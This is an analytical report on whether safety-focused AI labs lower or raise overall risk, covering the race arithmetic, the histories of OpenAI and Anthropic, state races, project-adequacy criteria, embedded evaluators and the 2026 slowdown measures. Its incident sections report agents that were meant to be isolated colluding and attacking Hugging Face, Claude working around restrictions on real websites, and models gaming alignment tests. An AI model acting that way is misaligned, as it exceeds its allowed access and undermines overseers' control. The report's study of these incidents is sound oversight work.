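3. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if pc + (1 − p)r' is less than r, which rearranges to p(r' − c) > r' − r.

The left side is the benefit of the careful project winning some of the time, and the right side is the harm from its entry making everyone else less cautious.

Suppose p is 0.25, c is 0.10 and r is 0.30. If the rivals' risk rises to 0.35, the left side is 0.0625 and the right side is 0.05, so entry cuts the total risk from 30 percent to 28.75 percent. If the rivals' risk rises to 0.40, the left side is 0.075 and the right side is 0.10, so entry raises the total risk to 32.5 percent, even though the newcomer's risk is a quarter of its rivals'.

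The table shows how far the rivals' risk can rise from 30 percent before entry does more harm than good.

| Newcomer's chance of winning | If its own risk is 10% | If its own risk is 20% | If its own risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 25% | 6.7 points | 3.3 points | 0 |
| 50% | 20 points | 10 points | 0 |

A project with little chance of winning can do net harm by raising its rivals' risk only slightly. If it has a 10 percent chance and raises that risk by four points, it does net harm even if its own AI would be perfectly safe. But if the project makes its rivals more careful, so that r' is below r, entry helps whenever the project is no more dangerous than the rivals were before.

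Founders are most likely to misjudge c, because they are judging themselves. In the example where r' is 0.35, entry helps only if c is below 15 percent. A founder who thinks her own risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 30 percent should use the average, 20 percent, and stay out. She should also estimate her project's risk for a close race, when it would have little time for precautions. Outsiders, and even rivals, may give her a better estimate than her own staff.

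A new project's effect on risk also depends on which rival's chance of winning it reduces. Suppose there are two rivals, each with an even chance of winning, and one would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster if it won while the other would carry a 50 percent risk. The total risk is 30 percent. A newcomer with a 10 percent risk and a 25 percent chance of winning cuts the total to 20 percent if it takes that chance entirely from the careless rival, but leaves it at 30 percent if it takes it entirely from the careful one. A project that mainly attracts researchers and donors who care about safety may weaken the careful rival rather than the careless one.

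A project already in the race can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to push for first place. Pushing ahead is worth much less if the project has to become careless to do it. In the case where entry helped, p was 0.25 and r' was 0.35. Suppose heavy spending would raise p to 0.40. If the project's own risk stays at 10 percent, the spending lowers the total risk unless the rivals' risk rises above 41 percent. If the extra speed doubles the project's own risk to 20 percent, the total risk rises unless the rivals become slightly safer.

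### OpenAI's founding

The founders' private reasoning is unusually well documented because Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made many of their emails public. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collect them. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement".

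The public version came that December, when OpenAI (2015) said in its launch announcement that the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. OpenAI would be a nonprofit with no duty to make money for shareholders.

In the test's terms, the founders argued that the danger existed anyway and that they would be safer than Google. They said much less about how Google would respond. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team, and he asked Musk to let him raise everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to salaries that had been $175,000. By February 2016 Musk was writing that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

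A bidding war for researchers speeds up AI if higher pay draws more people into the field, or if both laboratories start to hurry. Otherwise it may not, since a researcher who moves from one laboratory to another still does about the same amount of research. Musk wanted OpenAI, at least, to hurry, and asked for "a high sense of urgency" there.

Openness was a further problem, because published research helps careless rivals as much as careful ones and so tends to raise r' in the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said the founders wanted AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely". In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing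 everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

The founders also thought their chances were low. Musk told the new staff that larger organizations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". Given what the founders knew in 2015, OpenAI looks like a weak way to guard against accidents, because it had a small chance of winning, it immediately provoked its main rival, and nobody had shown that it would be much safer.

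But the founders also wanted to keep one company from ending up with all the power. Musk feared what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A second strong laboratory makes that outcome less likely, even if it also makes an accident more likely. Someone who applies the test should therefore first decide whether a dictatorship run with perfectly obedient AI counts as a disaster. If it does, Google's r in 2015 was higher than its accident risk alone, and OpenAI's case was stronger.

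### The promise to step aside

OpenAI's charter addressed the worry about adding a competitor by promising that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

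In the race model, this could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the leader is three months ahead, precautions take 12 months, and the risk of disaster is 75 percent when enmity is 1. Suppose the runner-up is OpenAI and the next rival is nine months behind the leader. If OpenAI drops out, the risk falls to 25 percent, before counting any help its staff give with the precautions.

The leader gets this benefit only if it believes the promise while it is still deciding how fast to go. The charter gave it little to rely on, because OpenAI would decide, with no outside judge, whether a rival was value-aligned and had a better-than-even chance of success. A company is least likely to decide that a rival meets such conditions when it has the most to lose by saying so, and two companies can each sincerely believe that the other should step aside.

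OpenAI mentioned the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but not in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) noticed the omission when comparing the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the newer document, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Companies can collaborate in that way and then go straight back to racing, so this offers a careful leader much less than the charter did.

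A project loses little by stepping aside while it is a small nonprofit, but an enormous amount once it is a large company. A funder who wants a project to promise to step aside should therefore ask early, and insist on a trigger that someone outside the project can judge.

### Anthropic's founding and the race to the top

At OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders had worked out how AI improves with scale and led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models. When they started their own company, they faced a version of the problem that OpenAI's founders had faced with Google. Anthropic said that safety research that needs frontier models might speed up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

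Anthropic at first tried to do safety research without advancing what public models could do. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for this research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the best public models had narrowed the gap. So a company can study a strong model before releasing it, though perhaps only for as long as its investors will fund that.

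*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Zarkesh still thinks the founders were sincere, and blames the altruistic argument for keeping a company ahead if it is more likely than its competitors to do good. In Zarkesh's view, that argument makes it easier to compromise on safety.

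In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, which is the same comparison as in the test. But he relies less on Anthropic winning than on its effect on others, which he calls the race to the top. He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market pressure to make other companies adopt them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

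Amodei gives recruitment as his main example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Published safety methods can spread in a similar way, because competitors can use them.

Amodei acknowledges a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, but in an October exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said it was "hugely more effective" at the frontier. He doesn't quantify the difference in either statement. A project that would have most of the same influence from second place should probably stay there, while one that would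 have very little may have a case for pushing ahead.

### What Mowshowitz and MIRI object to

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and draws its competitors into both. He thinks this would be worthwhile only if Anthropic's "top" were good enough, and he considers that "top" woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can raise standards from second or joint first place.

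The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. If he is right, a careful company's risk, c, is much lower than a careless one's, and it matters a lot who wins. Mowshowitz doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough. Suppose everyone's risk is high, say 85 percent for the rivals and 80 percent for the careful project, which again has a 25 percent chance of winning. Entering the race then does net harm if it raises the rivals' risk by even two points.

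Anthropic's 2023 analysis supports this. Anthropic expected its work to matter most if safety is difficult but solvable. If safety turns out to be easy, its work matters much less, because a catastrophe is unlikely anyway. Anthropic said that if safety is close to impossible, its job would be to prove this and help the world stop the development of dangerous AI. It said it should act as though safety might be close to impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out. A careful project that takes this possibility seriously has to be ready to use its position to end the race, even if it is winning.

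Since MIRI doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, it sees little difference between a careful winner and a careless one. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI's Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) also makes a moral objection. He is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he has no doubt that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic can't treat the race as inevitable and simply compete as well as it can. Soares also thinks its leaders play down the danger in public, which makes it harder for anyone else to act.

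Alexander would answer that a careful company that quits outright gives up the backup plan. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks this objection addresses a weak version of a pause. A company could stop training its most capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no other company paused. A careful project therefore has options between racing as fast as it can and leaving the field.

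### When the careful project is a country

Governments face the same decision, with armies attached. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program on the model of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state's race to superintelligence defeats itself. They don't dispute the assumptions behind such a race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to be worth winning:

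1. If the advantage is decisive, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Secrecy won't help much, because a rival that can spy will keep up, and a rival that can't may attack.
2. A system strong enough to defeat any army is the worst possible system to lose control of. To get that far ahead of everyone, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to work out how to control it.
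3. If the project stays under control, the few people who run it will have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. An American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

A rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back yields 10q on average, and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A state should therefore hold back if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

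That bar is very low only because a state gains so little by racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If a lone racer got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Officials who think they could control a superintelligence and avoid a war will put the payoff for racing alone high, so the game by itself won't persuade them not to race.

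Another of their examples shows how a choice that serves the national interest can make human survival less likely. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. If the US government considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. But suppose that only a quarter of the Chinese cases would end in loss of control. Building then halves the danger to the United States, from 20 percent to 10, but doubles the danger to humanity, from 5 percent to 10.

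Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program intended to win a race could start one. They are less hopeful about checking what a rival is doing, because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Katzke and Futerman had expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks less likely in 2026, when commercial companies use their own AI products to help build the next generation.

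The argument is strongest against an all-out race by a state and doesn't rule out every kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Lifland, who wants the United States to pause and negotiate, would resume development if China seemed determined to race regardless, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. A private company has less reason to fear an air strike from its competitors, but the points about control and concentrated power apply equally to it. A foreign government that fears a data center also may not care whether a company or a state owns it.

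### Whether these companies raised standards or sped up the race

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic raised standards. CA23 calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but says it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This is stronger evidence than a chief executive's claim because it comes from a critic. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. According to Amodei, a White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September proposals, but their responses don't commit them to acting. Amodei's recruitment stories are plausible, but he doesn't name the companies or the practices. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give rivals a false idea of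 its importance.

Competitors don't always follow a careful project's example. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use. Desmarais reports that OpenAI had signed a deal with the Department of War by the end of the month. Some users rewarded Anthropic's refusal by boycotting ChatGPT in favor of Claude, but this wasn't enough to prevent the deal. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on AI chips while Anthropic continued to back them.

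There is also evidence that careful projects speed up the race. OpenAI's emails show a new competitor raising pay and urgency within weeks. In Anthropic's case, the critic Nathan Calvin cites an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replies that the spending was ordinary business and came before his call to slow down, but he agrees that the company could have handled the remark better. He also lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California AI safety law.

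These lists describe what Anthropic did, but the test also requires knowing what its rivals would have done if it had never existed, which nobody can observe. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which could have made OpenAI faster, more careful, or both. If OpenAI had never existed, the same researchers might have made Google faster, or another billionaire might have started something similar a year later. Without OpenAI there would probably have been no Anthropic either, so OpenAI is partly responsible for any good or harm that Anthropic did.

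Even a clear case of acceleration may have had a benefit. Alexander thinks ChatGPT made a global pause more likely by making the public aware of what AI might do. A quieter race might have reached the same point later, with fewer people paying attention.

An analyst can at least work out how much influence would make up for a given amount of acceleration. In the earlier example, with p = 0.25, c = 0.10 and r = 0.30, the project's entry lowers the total risk from 30 percent to 25 percent if its rivals stay as careful as before. If entry also brings dangerous AI forward, and each month lost adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk, including the newcomer's, ten months of acceleration cancel the benefit. If the newcomer's example also cuts its rivals' risk by four points, the total risk falls by another three points, because the rivals win three quarters of the time. That reduction offsets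 another six months of acceleration.

The half point a month is a guess, but the months and the influence can partly be checked against records. Rivals' internal documents would show whether a company released a model early because of Anthropic, or adopted a safety test because it was losing job candidates. Musk's lawsuit opened such records for OpenAI's first years. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could ask for later records without another lawsuit.

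## How to judge whether a project can be trusted with a lead

A lead helps only if the project holding it is actually careful, and a project's founders are the people most likely to overrate how careful it is. Funders, officials and job applicants need a way to judge this from outside. In November 2017, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like. He answered with a list of requirements, published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

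### The six dimensions

Yudkowsky described several levels for each dimension, starting with a token effort. In the table, the weak project is at that level, and the strong one reaches the level he called adequate. He didn't explain how an outsider could tell which level a project has reached, so the checks in the last column are this report's additions.

| Dimension | Weak project | Strong project | What an outsider can check |
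|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge don't actually oppose work on alignment | Every board member understands the danger, and would let technical leaders erase the system to stop a reckless release | Who appoints the board, and who can overrule a safety decision |
| Control over publication | Staff can withhold a risky discovery, at some cost to their standing | Everyone agrees on the need for secrecy, and people see only what their work requires | Written publication rules, and examples of results the project held back |
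| Security against theft | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't steal the system unnoticed without an exceptional effort | Results of break-in tests by outsiders |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vaguely that everyone should benefit | Leaders have an explicit plan to protect everyone's values and rights, and put avoiding harm first | Legal limits on how leaders may use the system, and what they have given up |
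| Alignment mindset | Some leaders know that AI won't automatically obey, and have hired a safety team | An expert in how AI can fail leads the technical work and can insist on safety | A written list of safety assumptions, and occasions when the expert stopped something |
| Resources | Enough money and talent to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else | Computing power, funds and the calendar lead |

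Yudkowsky wanted the person in charge to have the alignment mindset, which means asking what the whole safety plan takes for granted, writing those assumptions down, and having people monitor whether they are still true. An ordinarily cautious project instead thinks of ways its AI could go wrong and adds a safeguard against each. A project trusted with a lead should also build the least powerful system that can do the job, since extra capability makes alignment harder.

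He thought this was the hardest dimension because people who lack the skill can't easily recognize it. A board can hire a head of safety without being able to tell a deep thinker from someone who only talks well about risk. Outsiders have the same problem, so the table lists documents and past decisions to ask for.

### How one weakness undoes the others

Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year when the project's system would be powerful enough to destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards, but the project could not yet use it safely to stop others from building a similar system. During that period, a thief could undo everything the project had done well, and so could a board that decided to publish the code. Even if only the key ideas leaked, he thought a careless rival might build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labor.

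Commitment to the common good matters because, he thought, the first project would have to supervise all later ones, so its leaders could veto almost any use of very advanced AI. If they were selfish, good security and a well-aligned system would only make their power more secure.

The weakest dimension matters most, as some rough arithmetic shows. If each of the six has an independent 90 percent chance of holding through the dangerous period, the chance that all six hold is 53 percent. If security has only a 20 percent chance, the total falls to 12 percent. Making one of the other five perfect would then raise the total only to 13 percent, while raising security to 90 percent would restore it to 53. Real weaknesses are not independent, since a board that ignores the danger will probably also underspend on security, but a funder should still ask about the worst dimension first.

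Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to mergers. If a project that screens its staff thoroughly merges with one that only asks its staff to sign confidentiality agreements, the combined project includes unscreened people. An outsider judging a project should therefore also assess its partners and contractors.

### Why money is on the list, and what it costs

A careful project without a lead has little time to be careful, and it can't get a lead without researchers and computing power. In 2017 Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for the two-year lead he wanted. He blamed Musk for ruining its chances by starting an arms race. No company is close to having a two-year lead now.

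Raising money can weaken a project on the other five dimensions. Investors may want seats on the board. Customers need access to the models, which lets rivals distill them. A larger staff and more data centers give thieves more ways in.

Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of gaining a useful lead and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of using it carefully. The chance that it gains a lead and uses it carefully is 28 percent. A new investor raises the chance of a lead to 60 percent but wants faster releases, which cuts the chance of careful use to 40 percent. The combined chance falls to 24 percent. The investment helps only if the chance of careful use stays above about 47 percent.

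Anthropic's record has evidence on both sides. Calvin also complains that the company dropped its promise to pause and adopted a weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The costly decisions Amodei cited in reply also include delaying Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Such decisions are better evidence than a mission statement. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company most wants flexibility.

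### Whether the standard is too high

MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all these conditions, although it could see ways for projects to meet them. An executive could reasonably object that a test everyone fails doesn't help choose between existing companies. Officials also can't use the part of the test that depends on its author, Yudkowsky. He wrote that a project could reach the right mindset essentially only by trusting him or Soares, though he wouldn't rule out one led technically by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

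The reply is that the standard depends on how difficult the task is, regardless of what companies find practical. An engineer wouldn't approve the best of several bridge designs if all of them would collapse under traffic. On this view, the fact that no project passes is a reason to slow all of them down rather than relax the standard.

That reply is convincing if Yudkowsky was right about a long period in which one leak or mistake could end the world. Someone who expects early failures to be small and visible can accept a lower standard, because a project will have chances to learn from them. Even then, the levels are useful for comparing projects or checking whether one is getting better or worse. Yudkowsky warned against some attempts to reach the highest levels. For example, a project that sought military-grade security would probably have to accept a government or army in command, and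 he didn't expect the people in charge to understand the danger.

A more practical gap in his list is that none of the six dimensions requires a project to let outsiders check it. The demand for secrecy makes checking harder, and Dai argued that a closed team may also miss its own mistakes. The most important new evidence from 2026 comes from attempts to give a few outsiders access without publishing everything.

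### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

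Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

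The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic's work have already improved. Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could rely only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For its later study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR had extensive internal data and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

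The terms of a review determine how much a pass should raise confidence in a project. Suppose an official thinks a project is equally likely to be careful or careless, and a careful project passes a review 95 percent of the time. If a strict review also passes 20 percent of careless projects, a pass raises her confidence that the project is careful from 50 to 83 percent. If the company can limit the review so much that 80 percent of careless projects pass, a pass raises it only to 54 percent.

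Even with full access, evaluators would lack a standard comparable to the legal minimum that supervisors use to judge a bank's capital. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence about risk so that researchers can debate it and develop standards, instead of asking the public to trust a private verdict. Her argument is strong while the methods are so immature, although publishing everything would help rivals and thieves.

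Evaluators are also a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A company that gives evaluators access has to make sure they are as secure as its own staff.

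### What METR's review of the August risk report found

A safety policy usually sets warning thresholds so that a company takes precautions before the danger is large. Outsiders can learn a lot from whether the company admits to crossing one.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR's November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

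The claim that the speed-up was still below a factor of two was also less certain in the private version of the August report than in the public one. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both statements may be honest, but the public one is more reassuring. Nobody else would have known about the difference if an outsider had not read the private version.

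Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This is a point in the company's favor, because the policy counts expected acceleration and the company could have kept arguing that it hadn't met the threshold. The timing also suggests that outside pressure may have mattered, but can't prove it.

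Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were partly guesses, so a company may have good reasons to rewrite them. An outsider should compare the old and new wording to see whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic chose to disclose bad news in its August report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company downgraded its February verdict. That gap is a serious failure of monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still thought slightly better of the company afterward, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected it to reveal them all. Judges who penalize every disclosure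 will favor companies that don't look for problems or don't report them.

### What the incidents say about the companies

Outsiders can learn more about a project from its incidents than from its policies, if they can see how the staff responded. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The cheating usually began with agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake.

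Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activity leading up to the breach to May, two months before the main attack. To judge how careful OpenAI was, an outsider would want to know who noticed the earlier activity, what they did about it, and who had the authority to stop the tests. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer these questions because the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problem were all outside the scope of their work.

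OpenAI did cooperate in other ways, sharing more than a thousand complete transcripts and inviting the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. It also says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. But it could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but admitted that some of their judgment calls while drafting and editing were affected because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders. METR took no payment for the work, which shows that financial independence isn't enough if evaluators depend on companies for access to the next incident.

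A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, with a law requiring it if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more modest proposal, in which companies log every incident and let outsiders investigate the causes of the worst ones. An outsider can easily check whether a company has agreed to this.

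Anthropic reported its own incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is what a careful project should do when it can't yet trust its controls. The speed of detection was less impressive, since one action from July took two months to come to light, as Fortune reported in October.

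A company's explanation of an incident is evidence of its alignment mindset. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. A setup error can explain how a model reached a real system, but not why the model kept going. A project that treats each incident as a setup error will fix the settings but not the model's behavior.

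These failures extend beyond two companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessments that cover several companies at once are especially useful for deciding which one to support.

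### What employees' doubts mean

Employees can see things that evaluators miss. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found these internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

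These doubts are worrying evidence about the models but ambiguous evidence about the companies. A project whose staff notice danger and talk about it may be healthier than one where nobody complains. "Many employees" also doesn't tell us how many, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. We should judge a project's leadership by whether the doubters can change a decision.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the Hugging Face incident supports this, since the agents attacked during OpenAI's own tests. So outsiders should ask what a company does with its models before release. An evaluator could survey the staff anonymously every few months, asking whether they think the strongest internal model is safe to use and whether they could stop its use if they thought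 it wasn't.

### Signs that a project is losing its carefulness

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. If several appear within a year, funders and officials should stop helping the project get ahead until it can explain them.

- It weakens a safety threshold just as its models reach it.
- Its public statements about risk are more reassuring than its internal ones.
- It narrows evaluators' access, or redacts their conclusions as well as their evidence.
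- Outsiders find its incidents first, or it takes longer and longer to report them.
- It blames each incident on a setup error and never changes how it trains its models.
- Nobody can name a recent release or experiment that the safety staff stopped.
- Investors, customers or a government gain the power to overrule safety decisions.
- Employees who object leave, or tell evaluators that objecting is pointless.

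## How to spend a lead and how to slow down together

A lead improves safety only if the project that holds it gives some of it up. The project can delay training or release, move staff from capabilities research to safety work, or restrict its use of a new model until people have tested it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was doing all of these, so funders and officials now have a real case to study.

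### What each measure does

Moving staff to safety research speeds up work that people can divide among themselves, but delaying dangerous capabilities also allows time for work that must be done in order. Suppose a safety method needs two months of sequential work and 300 researcher-months of divisible work. With 50 researchers it takes eight months (2 + 300/50). Adding another 100 researchers cuts that to four months, if they are as productive as the first 50. Adding more people can't cut it below two months, so a project that expects dangerous capabilities sooner than that has to delay them.

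Staff who move from capabilities teams also slow the company's capabilities research, which hiring safety researchers from outside doesn't do.

Restricting a new model's use slows the loop in which AI builds AI. It also gives people time to look for hidden faults before the model helps train its successor. If a model has aims its developers don't know about, it could pass them on or weaken the tests meant to find them.

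### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Amodei announced the measures on November 30. Anthropic had decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

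Nolan also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people do nearly 12 person-years of work in six weeks and 100 person-years in a full year. If the transfers last, they will probably matter more than the delay.

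Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with capabilities research. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the company may lengthen the wait.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, which has delayed some launches. The pause protects the public from misuse and makes distillation harder, but it doesn't slow research inside the company. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

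Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the new training schedule with the old one and checking how the company used its chips during the six weeks.

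### Why six weeks of delay may gain only a few days

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would postpone dangerous AI. Its computer model simulates a takeoff in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. The forecasters compare when AI reaches some milestone with and without each measure. Lifland reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

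The forecasters expect more from waiting periods. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines their figures with Lifland's.

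| Measure | Milestone | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
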